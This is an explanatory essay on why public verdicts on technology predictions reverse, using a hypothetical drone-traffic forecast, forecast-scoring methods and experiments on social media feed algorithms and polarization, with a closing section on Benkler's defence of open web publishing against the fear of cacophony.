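# Why Verdicts on Technology Predictions Reverse, and When It Is Too Early to Judge Warnings About AI

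## What does it mean for the verdict on a prediction to reverse?

A technology prediction is a claim about how a machine, medium or technique will affect the people who live with it. A verdict is a judgment by scholars, journalists or the public that the prediction is right or wrong, and it reverses when that judgment changes from one to the other. A warning is a prediction of harm, usually made because the person wants somebody to act on it.

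Opinion about social media's effect on politics, for example, has reversed more than once, and large experiments have not settled the question. In *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger (2025) describes a tension in the most ambitious of them between precise statistical estimates and broad knowledge of how the platforms affect society.

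Verdicts on predictions about AI have begun to reverse in the same way, but faster. Commentators called some warnings about AI refuted in 2025 and vindicated in 2026. The predictions are of three kinds: forecasts of fast progress, warnings of harm from use, and warnings of loss of control. Harm from use covers both lost jobs and misuse, in which people use an AI system as a tool to do harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

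### The five parts of a prediction

Suppose that in 2025 a transport analyst writes: delivery drones will cut city van traffic by a fifth by 2030 unless they are restricted. The sentence is short and, for its genre, unusually careful. It has five parts:

- the event: van traffic in cities falls
- the cause: delivery drones make it fall
- the size: a fifth
- the horizon, which is the date or period by which the event is supposed to happen: 2030
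- the conditions: nobody restricts the drones

Suppose 2030 has passed, and road sensors measured van traffic that year at 88% of its 2025 level. Economists estimate that without drones, online shopping would have raised it to 110%. In 2028, several of the cities banned drones from flying at night.

Suppose an analyst predicted that drones would cut traffic by 20 percent by 2030 if cities did not restrict them. One judge sees that traffic fell by only 12 percent and calls the prediction wrong. A second judge compares traffic in 2030 with what it would have been without drones. If traffic started at 100, fell to 88, and would otherwise have risen to 110, then drones cut it by 20 percent, and this judge calls the prediction right. A third judge points out that cities did restrict drones, so the analyst made no claim about what would happen in that case, and neither verdict is justified.

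All three judges are honest and accept the same figures, but the analyst didn't specify what "cut" is measured from or whether a night ban counts as a restriction. If the public accepts the first judge's verdict in 2031 and the second's in 2033, the verdict will have reversed even though nobody has discovered anything new.

Most public predictions are less specific than this one. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) complained that high-status pundits describe vivid scenarios without giving the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. He thinks they do this because the world keeps surprising them, and vagueness protects their standing with people who already agree with them. Forecasting tournaments, which Tetlock helped to develop, instead require entrants to attach a number to a well-defined outcome within a well-defined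 period, and the organisers keep score.

### Three kinds of reversal

Suppose the public decided in 2031 that the analyst was wrong, and a few years later everyone says the analyst was right, or the reverse. Quite different things could have happened in between.

A verdict may reverse because people get better evidence about the same claim and the same year. An audit in 2032 finds that a software fault made the sensors count some vans twice, and that the true figure for 2030 was 79. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, points out in its guide to checking forecasts that the exact truth is often hard to know, because measurement, sampling and analysis all introduce errors. It adds that forecasters can ignore those errors when they are much smaller than the error in the forecast. In the drone case, the sensors were off by nine points, which is more than the eight points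 by which the analyst seemed to have missed. This kind of reversal shows that the earlier judge misread the evidence, though perhaps because the sensors were faulty and not because the judge was careless.

A verdict may also reverse because the world has changed. Suppose that in 2034 a cheaper battery lets drones carry heavy parcels, van traffic drops to 60, and newspapers announce that the drone enthusiasts were right after all. A judge who said in 2031 that drones had not emptied the streets was still correct about that year. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding still holds at a later time than the one in which researchers established it. In one of its examples, governments that censored the press used to get favourable media coverage in return, but this stopped working once enough people carried phones with cameras and internet access.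 The early research on censorship need not have been mistaken.

Better statistics cannot repair this. To carry a finding from one setting to another, researchers look in the old setting for cases that resemble those in the new one in every respect that matters, and give those cases more weight. This works only if such cases exist. Every study of censorship from before the mid-2000s comes from a world without smartphones, so the old data contain no suitable cases. Munger argues that the list of relevant circumstances keeps growing in this way, and that online behaviour is the worst affected because it changes faster than academics can study it. Taken to the limit, the argument would mean that all knowledge lapses with each large shock. Munger concedes that this is extreme, and that in practice analysts judge which old circumstances are most similar to the new ones. *Gnostic notes on temporal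 validity*, a reply to a later version of the argument, says its conclusions may be too pessimistic for working researchers, and notes that they apply to an analyst who refuses to make strong assumptions.

A prediction about a specific date has a fixed answer, since nothing that happens in 2034 can change how much van traffic there was in 2030. But an undated claim such as "drones reduce van traffic" can be false in one decade and true in the next. A verdict on an undated claim should therefore say what date it applies to, though verdicts rarely do.

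The remaining possibility is that people have swapped one claim for another. Suppose that by 2033 residents are fed up with the noise over their gardens, and columnists write that the drone optimists were badly wrong. The analyst had predicted fewer vans, not that people would like the drones that replaced them. Here the event has changed, but people can change any other part of the prediction too. They may drop "by a fifth", turn "by 2030" into "eventually", or forget the clause about restrictions. A forecaster who exaggerated can look right once people forget the size, while forgetting the condition can make a careful forecaster look wrong. Often nobody notices the change, because the same people are still arguing about the same technology under the same name.

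A reader can check whether the claim was swapped between verdicts by writing out all five parts of the claim each verdict was about and comparing them. If any part differs, the verdicts are about different claims and both may be sound. The comparison can fail when a prediction is very vague, because the original never specified a size or a horizon. It is then hard to tell whether the later judge replaced the claim or read it in one of the ways it always allowed.

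### Good forecasts of things that did not happen

The drone analyst spoke as if the future were certain. A more careful analyst would have given a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 percent confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Numbers matter here because people interpret words for probability differently. When the forecasting firm Good Judgment asked workshop participants what probability they understood by "a fair chance", the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. A forecaster who says "a fair chance" can therefore claim credit if the event happens and deny having been wrong if it doesn't.

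Suppose the analyst had given the drop in traffic a 20 percent chance, and it happened. That would not prove the analyst wrong, because events with a 20 percent chance should happen about one time in five. A forecaster whose 20 percent events never happened would be overestimating their chances.

The 2016 American presidential election shows how hard people find this. On election day, Nate Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in the low 70s percent, while Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium had put it above 99 percent. Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016) compared the two forecasters before the result was known. Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017) reported that pundits blamed pollsters and forecasters when Donald Trump won, and that Silver attributed the surprise to the media's assumptions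 rather than the data. Both forecasters had Clinton ahead, so they look equally wrong if they are judged only by whether they picked the winner.

A standard way to do better is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On this one election Wang scores at least 0.98 and Silver about 0.5. Someone who knew nothing about politics and said "fifty-fifty" would have scored 0.25, better than both, so one event cannot rank forecasters reliably. As CAWCR says, a single probability forecast is difficult to verify. Meteorologists instead check a whole set of forecasts, for example by seeing whether it rained on about 20 percent of the days to which they gave a 20 percent chance. A single result can still be strong evidence against a forecaster who gave it almost no chance.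 How strong depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

People seldom make a set of predictions about technology. They usually give one warning about one invention, so there is only one outcome to check.

*What is a good forecast?*, by the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), distinguishes consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happened) and value (it helps somebody decide). In ordinary speech, a forecast of good quality is one that made good use of what anybody could have known at the time, regardless of the outcome. A judge needs this ordinary sense of quality to be fair to a forecaster.

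People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants descriptions of decisions along with the results, and found that participants rated the decisions themselves more highly when the results were good. Their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. He, or his physician, decides to go ahead. Some participants then read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all of them rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

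The risk was 8 percent in every version, but participants who read of a success rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read of a failure, a large effect by the standards of psychology. Even among participants who said that the outcome should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error. The effect was smaller (0.21 to 0.53) in the original experiment, where each person rated both versions, and some said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The public, like the later participants who saw only one version, always sees one outcome and has no other to compare it with. The size of the effect may not carry over to forecasters, because judging a prediction is not the same as judging a decision to operate, but the same bias probably affects how they are judged.

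### What would have happened otherwise

The judge who called the drone analyst right relied on an estimate that van traffic would have reached 110 without drones. No sensor recorded that number. It is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the technology, or without the action people took against its harms. Any statement that one thing caused another contains a counterfactual, and nobody can observe it directly. If the drone company's economist estimates 115 and the van drivers' union estimates 95, then the 88 that the sensors recorded is a cut of 23 percent by the economist's estimate and 7 percent by the union's.

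In a later session of the same class, Tetlock described asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives thought it probably would have, and liberals thought it probably would not. The answers followed political ideology so closely that Tetlock could have used the question as an item on a scale of ideology. Tetlock compared this to running experiments in which scientists "always get to invent the data in the control group". To the experts, though, their answers felt like facts rather than inventions.

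Evidence constrains some counterfactuals more than others, however. A city that never allowed drones gives some idea of what other cities would have looked like without them. Tetlock also raised the possibility of collecting forecasts for both branches in advance. Before a war, for instance, forecasters could predict what will follow if the country invades and what will follow if it does not. Those who do well on the branch that happens might then deserve more trust about the other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who was in the room, objected that this works only where the two questions require the same knowledge, since someone who misjudged Washington might still have been right about Iraq.

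Counterfactuals cause the most trouble when we judge warnings. Suppose the van drivers' union sees the analyst's sentence as bad news about jobs and turns it into a conditional warning, a warning that harm will follow if a stated condition holds. The union warns that unless cities restrict drones, a fifth of van drivers will be out of work by 2030. If cities do nothing, the union was right if the jobs disappear and wrong if the drivers are still working in 2031. If cities restrict drones and the jobs disappear anyway, the union was right about the danger but wrong if it promised that restrictions would help. If cities restrict drones and the jobs survive, the warning is hard to judge because the outcome looks just like a false alarm, even if the restrictions saved the jobs.

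The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it deeply unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster they warned of doesn't happen. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as writing, "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." Jonas is right about the purpose of warnings, but his defence is too broad if it covers every disaster that didn't happen. It has force when somebody took action that could have prevented the harm, early enough and on a large enough scale, and it has more if places that did nothing fared worse.

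A warning can also be worth giving when the harm is unlikely. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where failing to forecast it can have such serious consequences that forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting it too often, even if this causes many false alarms. A union with a credence of only 0.2 in the loss of those jobs might reasonably speak up for the same reason.

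## How has the verdict on social media's political effects changed?

Around the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, many observers thought Facebook and Twitter would help people free themselves from dictators. After 2016, many people thought the same platforms threatened democracy. In 2023, large experiments found no effect on political attitudes, and some commentators asked whether the fear had been overblown. Later experiments have found effects in some conditions but not others, and most of the effects are small.

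### Liberation technology

In July 2010 the political scientist Larry Diamond published the essay *Liberation Technology* in the Journal of Democracy. Diamond used the term for any information or communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom, and he described citizens who used phones and the internet to report news, expose abuses and organise protests. Within months, protesters in Tunisia and then Egypt were using Facebook and Twitter to share videos and call people into the streets. Both countries' presidents had lost power by mid-February 2011, and many journalists credited social media.

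In *The Net Delusion*, the writer Evgeny Morozov disputed the belief that the internet naturally favours democracy, arguing that dictators could use it to watch dissidents, spread propaganda and keep everybody else entertained. The book came out in January 2011, the month Tunisia's president fled, and looked refuted within weeks. But it looked far-sighted a few years later, after the army had retaken power in Egypt and governments elsewhere had become good at online surveillance.

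In 2011 people judged the claim that social media brings down dictators to be right, and a few years later they judged it wrong. That claim had no time frame or conditions, and was cruder than what either Diamond or Morozov had argued. Diamond's essay also described how China, Iran and Malaysia filtered the internet and punished dissenters, and warned that political organisation would matter as well as technology. Morozov could accept that protesters used Facebook and still think that dictators would gain more from it.

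In *From Liberation to Turmoil*, Tucker, Theocharis and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why the same technology drew such opposite judgments. They argue that social media give a voice to people whom traditional media had left out of political discussion, and that anyone can use the platforms, including people with illiberal aims. The people left out include democrats under a dictatorship and, in a democracy, movements that want to overturn the system. If they are right, social media's effects could have looked completely different in 2016 than in 2011 even if the technology had not changed.

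### A threat to democracy

After British voters chose to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump in 2016, many scholars and journalists began to treat social media as a danger. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) traces their worry to the spread of misinformation, the promotion of toxic posts, and "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly what they already agree with. The last of these revived an older fear that open publishing would fragment the public. Critics mainly suspected feed algorithms, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, largely by predicting what will get clicks, likes and comments.

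The evidence from those years was weaker than the alarm suggested. If bubbles were the problem, showing people opposing views should help. Christopher Bail and colleagues tested this in October 2017 with 1,652 American Twitter users, some of whom followed a bot that reposted messages from the opposing political side. Republicans' existing views hardened by between 0.11 and 0.59 points on the researchers' scale, while Democrats' views did not change significantly, according to the summary in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news.

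Gauthier and colleagues note that in 2018 a different team had people deactivate their Facebook accounts and found that they became less politically polarized. Studies of Google's search results, some from the same year, found little sign of filter bubbles. So the claim that using Facebook polarizes people had some experimental support, but the claim about filter bubbles already looked doubtful.

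### The null results of 2023

Outside researchers could learn only so much without the platforms' help. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to work with 17 academics on a study of that year's presidential election. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds, and the academics had the final say over the text of the papers, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous. But he also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

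*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that bears most directly on feed algorithms. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, randomly chosen volunteers got a chronological feed, newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked one.

The change made a large difference to what people did and saw. The chronological group spent about a fifth less time on the platforms, and some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43 percent, while posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69 percent, from 2.6 percent of the feed to about 4.4 percent. Yet after three months the researchers detected no change in political knowledge, polarization over issues, or affective polarization (hostility towards people who support the other party).

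Two companion experiments gave similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the share of political news by more than half. Participants knew less about the news afterward but were no less polarized. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third, and none of eight measures of attitudes changed.

These results changed the tone of the debate. The paper on chronological feeds suggested that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarization. The title of the Niskanen Center's podcast episode about the studies, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, went a little further. The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, were more careful. They said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes, and that they did not know why. Perhaps three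 months was too short, the platforms had been around too long, or people had too many other sources of information. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* also called it unsurprising that people reported so little change over such a short period.

All of Stroud and Tucker's explanations are compatible with social media having large political effects. People who said the fear was overblown were answering a much wider question than the one the experiments tested, which was whether certain changes to a feed would undo polarization.

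### Sixty-three emergency changes

A year later, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged the findings themselves. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The ranked feed was the control condition, so the baseline for the chronological feed had changed partway through the study.

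Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 41 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. How much of that difference could the emergency changes explain?

Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22 percent. The true correction could be smaller, because the drop began nearly six weeks into the thirteen-week experiment, or larger, because a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. On these figures,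 the ranked feed probably still held less untrustworthy material than the chronological one, but the size of the gap is weak evidence about Facebook in an ordinary month.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This answers part of the criticism, because they never claimed to have tested every possible feed. But readers couldn't learn from that general caution that the ranking system had changed during the study. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a later exchange between critics and two of the project's researchers, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The editors of Science, which had published the experiment, thought the problem serious enough to write an editorial about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science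 Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The null result on attitudes still holds, but more narrowly. Three months of a chronological feed did not make people less polarized than three months of the feed Meta ran in late 2020, which for part of that time contained unusually little misinformation. If Facebook's normal ranking did more harm, this comparison could have missed it. Bagchi and colleagues present this as a problem of what Munger calls temporal validity, and it is an extreme case because the conditions changed during the experiment.

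### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed also changes more than one kind of content at once. It showed Facebook users fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones, and if both matter, their effects could cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their paper appeared in *Science* in 2025.

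The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as the posts loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

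On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group did, while people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to roughly three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. This comparison makes a small shift sound large, but it also suggests that the rise has been slow. The margin of error on the 2.1-degree shift runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. Participants also felt less anger and sadness while scrolling through the milder feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers do not show how long the warmer feelings toward the other party lasted.

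Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used an extension that could alter their feeds on all three of Facebook, Reddit and X. Some kept the normal ranking, and others got one of five alternatives that, for example, promoted posts both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable or added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with how widely people's answers varied. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not change.

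Stray and colleagues had named ten main outcomes in advance, and three of them changed by a statistically significant amount. Chance alone would often produce one such result in ten but rarely three, so at least one of the changes was probably real, though the polarization result itself could still be due to chance.

These two experiments make it hard to argue that a feed's content has no effect on how partisans feel about each other. They don't show that the platforms' own algorithms made those feelings worse, because the researchers tested feeds they had designed themselves.

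### Switching a feed on and switching it off

In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. That July, the polling firm YouGov recruited active American users and asked which feed they already used. It then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, for a small payment.

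Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had started on X's algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one. Because the second group had been using X without a ranked feed, the experiment could also test the effect of moving people onto one, whereas the Meta experiment had only moved people off one.

Among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm moved to the right politically. Their answers on an index of all the questions about policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Twenty-five percent of them called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also less likely, by 7 percentage points, to have a positive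 view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the movement, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on the same attitudes. This group was three times as large as the other group, so a shift of 0.12 back towards the left would very probably have been detectable. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how polarized their feelings were.

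Turning the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but turning it off did not change them back. The researchers attribute this to the accounts that people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that participants would see under each setting. News organisations supplied 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 percent in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22 to 27 percent. Conservative posts were somewhat more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts only slightly more common. People who switched to the algorithm then began to follow conservative activists.

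Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, none of which belongs to an activist. The algorithm shows this user some activists' posts, and the user follows ten of those activists. If the user later goes back to the chronological feed, it will still include posts from those ten. A researcher who compares the two settings at that point will find little difference in the user's opinions. That finding would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the algorithm had never had any effect.

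The volunteers in Meta's experiment were in much the same position. They had already used ranked feeds, some for years, and both the treatment and control groups kept the friends, pages and groups they had picked up in that time. Three months without ranking can therefore leave attitudes as they were, even if the first months with ranking had changed them. Deactivating an account also removes everything the person follows, which may be why the 2018 deactivation experiment did find an effect. The result of a later experiment, in which Facebook and Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election, is less clear. Deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, but not by enough to meet the threshold set in advance.

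On X in 2023, switching the algorithm on had an effect, but switching it off during the same months did not. Differences between Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 might explain why the X study found an effect and the Facebook study did not, but they can't explain the different results within X.

The explanation for why this happens is less certain than the results. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two separate groups. People in those groups had chosen their original feeds, and those who used the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. The evidence on which accounts people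 followed is also thin. It covers 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed, and the gap of 3.7 percentage points in the share who followed any conservative account amounts to about ten people.

The 0.12 figure also deserves some caution. The team based the sample size on its budget, without formally calculating beforehand how many people it needed. When a fairly small group yields a significant result, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Most participants also reported their own compliance with the assigned feed, and about 85 percent said they had mostly stuck to it.

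Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected comments from four outside academics. All four thought the work was sound, and their reservations were mostly about how far it generalises. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies online behaviour in Rome, saw the result as complementing Meta's. On this view, the algorithm promotes whatever holds people's attention, which was conservative posts that summer but could be something else in another country.

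X's effects already appear to vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of months. A study of 715 Americans found that X showed more "ragebait" to Democrats than to others, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Repeating the 2023 experiment now might reveal a shift in a different direction or no shift at all.

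### What comparing individual users cannot show

Each of these experiments compares one group of users with another, so it can't detect an effect that reaches both groups equally. Suppose ranked feeds reward angry posts, and over ten years politicians learn to be angrier. People who read X in chronological order see the angrier politicians too, as do people who only watch television. If this made everybody 10 degrees colder towards the other party, and reading a ranked feed added 1 degree, even a perfect experiment would measure an effect of only 1 degree.

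Comparing individual users can miss system-level effects, which are effects on a whole society or market. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking has such an effect because people who post learn from it what spreads, and this gradually changes what there is to read. If so, mixed results on short-term persuasion would be compatible with serious harm to public debate.

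Researchers on several of the experiments recognise the problem. Iyer recounts that people with chronological feeds in Meta's study still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. In a letter to Science, Messing, a researcher at New York University, added that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise the network of relationships itself. Stray and colleagues expect their alternatives would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, partly because posters' incentives would change. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that reduces the influence of the most prolific posters. The feed cut exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment, but this experiment also compared feeds, so it couldn't show what those posters would do after a year of smaller audiences.

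The danger of this argument is that people can use it to defend any claim. That experiments would miss an effect does not show that it exists, and a system-level effect could also be good, or could offset the harm to individual users. Anyone who believes in a system-level effect needs separate evidence for it.

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by the economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, compared regions that got fast mobile internet at different times. They found that its arrival lowered people's approval of their governments, especially where the state censored the traditional press but not the internet. Comparing whole regions captures effects on people who never went online, but it can't separate the effects of social media from those of everything else on a phone. It is also unclear whether the loss of confidence is bad, since some governments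 don't deserve their people's confidence.

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles in *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy* (2023). Studies often linked digital media to more political participation and more exposure to news, particularly in autocracies and young democracies. They also linked it to falling trust and to growing populism and polarization, more markedly in established democracies. Most of the articles report correlations, so the review can't establish how much of this digital media caused. But the pattern fits Tucker and colleagues' argument well, and it suggests that the optimists of 2011 and the pessimists of 2016 were to some extent describing different countries.

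### Which claims reversed

If we write out the claims in full, as we did with delivery drones, we find fewer real reversals than the changes of mood suggest. The verdict on the claim that social media helps people organise against dictators has not reversed. After 2016, public attention moved to rising hostility and distrust in other countries. The cruder claim that social media brings down dictators did go from right to wrong, mainly because governments adapted, and Morozov's reputation improved for the same reason.

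In 2023, people who had worried that social media was damaging democracy were similarly told that the worry was overblown, but researchers had tested only whether a few months of a different feed would repair the damage. The verdict on that narrower question has been steady. Returning to a chronological feed did not reduce affective polarization on Facebook or Instagram in 2020, or on X in 2023.

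The clearest reversal concerns the general lesson many people took from the Meta studies, that feed algorithms don't change political opinions. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that broad, and Gauthier and colleagues provide one, although their evidence comes from 1,206 people using one platform, X, in one summer. Another experiment that switches an algorithm on, preferably on a different platform, would make the reversal much more secure.

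The verdict on the fear that platforms' own ranking makes partisans hate each other more has not reversed, because no experiment has yet confirmed the fear or ruled it out. Piccardi and colleagues showed that a feed can have that effect. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm over seven weeks and did not find the effect. Neither result is strong evidence about what happens when a whole country uses these platforms for ten years.

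## Was the fear of cacophony from open publishing right?

Before the web, anybody who wanted to address the public needed a printing press, a broadcasting licence or the goodwill of somebody who had one. By the late 1990s, a computer and a phone line were enough. In the 1997 case Reno v. ACLU, the US Supreme Court wrote that anybody with a phone line could become a town crier. Critics objected that if everyone could speak, no one would be heard. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler called this the "Babel objection" in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), and the later worry about filter bubbles grew out of it.

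The critics had made more specific claims. In *Why the Internet Will Be Bad for Democracy*, the economist Eli Noam (1999) accused the optimists of assuming that whatever helps one person will help society once everybody has it. Noam wrote that a century earlier, people would have expected cars to reduce pollution because there would be fewer horses. Similarly, he argued, the first campaigners to go online gained an advantage, but once their rivals followed, they would all spend more without any of them being ahead.

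Noam expected attention to go to "the best produced, the slickest, and the best promoted". Campaigns would have to pay for polished video, for games and lotteries to attract people, and for data on individual voters, so money would decide who got heard, much as it had on television.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had a different worry. In Benkler's summary of Sunstein's book *Republic.com*, people would each read a customised "Daily Me" and so have no common agenda to argue about. They would also gather in like-minded groups, whose members tend to push one another towards more extreme views.

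By the early 2000s other researchers had found that a tiny number of sites got most of the links, and they complained that the web was too concentrated. Benkler pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with Sunstein's fear, since people who all read the same few sites have something in common. But if a thousand conservatives all read one site and a thousand liberals all read another, attention is extremely concentrated and the public is still split in half.

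### Benkler's answer

Benkler thought it fair to compare the web with the twentieth century, when a small number of editors and owners chose what the public would see. Some optimists of the 1990s had instead imagined that everyone would be a pamphleteer with an audience. The web was bound to disappoint them, but no large democracy has ever let everyone speak to everyone else. A blog with 300 readers falls short of what the optimists imagined, but it is still an improvement on a letter that an editor threw away.

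The critics' best evidence came from research on how links are distributed across the web. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert showed that the number of links to a web page follows a power law, in which a few pages have an enormous number and most have almost none. The exponent for incoming links is about 2.1, so pages with 1,000 links are roughly 126 times rarer than pages with 100 (10^2.1 ≈ 126). Barabási and Albert suggested that this happens because new pages are more likely to link to pages that are already popular. Barabási concluded that the web's structure keeps us from seeing more than "a mere handful of the billion documents out there".

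Two computer scientists, Lada Adamic and Bernardo Huberman, soon objected that if this were the whole explanation, the oldest sites should be the most popular, and in their data they were not. Barabási and Albert replied that older sites did have more links on average, but they gave each site in their model its own growth rate. A new site could then overtake an old one if enough people found it interesting, though this was unlikely.

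Benkler accepted that attention was very unequal, and argued from four further findings that the inequality sorted speech without silencing most of it:

- Sites link mostly to others on the same subject. Researchers at IBM could find communities as narrow as Australian fire brigades from the pattern of links alone.
- Inside a small cluster, of hundreds or a few thousand pages, the inequality is milder. There are still a few stars, but many ordinary sites have dozens or even hundreds of links.
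- The web has a large core of pages with many routes between them. In one early survey it contained about 28 percent of all pages, while about 10 percent were cut off entirely.
- Most sites are only a few clicks from most others.

Together, these suggest how an unknown writer might reach the public. Suppose a nurse posts evidence that a common type of pump is faulty. A few other nurses who blog think it is right and link to it. Writers at a well-known medical site read those blogs and repeat the claim, and writers at a national political site see it there and repeat it too. At each stage, people who know something about the subject decide whether to pass it on, and no single editor can stop it because there are many routes.

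Benkler's main example is from October 2004, when Sinclair Broadcasting planned to show a film attacking the presidential candidate John Kerry on its 62 television stations shortly before the election. Nick Davis set up a site on a Monday to organise a boycott of Sinclair's advertisers, and by Friday it had received 300,000 visitors. One of the most popular political blogs had helped, but the idea of targeting local advertisers came from a reader's email to that blog.

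Benkler concedes that one story cannot refute a statistical pattern. We also know about this one because it succeeded, and we can't tell from it how many similar sites went up that year and found no readers. The amateurs filtered and organised very well, but they started from a Los Angeles Times report that broke the news of Sinclair's plans.

The network findings are better evidence, but they are about links, and the fear was about readers. Links are a reasonable guide to what people read when people find pages by following links or using a search engine that counts them, as Benkler assumed they did. They are a much poorer guide when a ranked feed chooses what each user sees. Most of Benkler's evidence dates from 1999 to 2005, so his answer to the Babel objection may have been right about those years but not about 2015.

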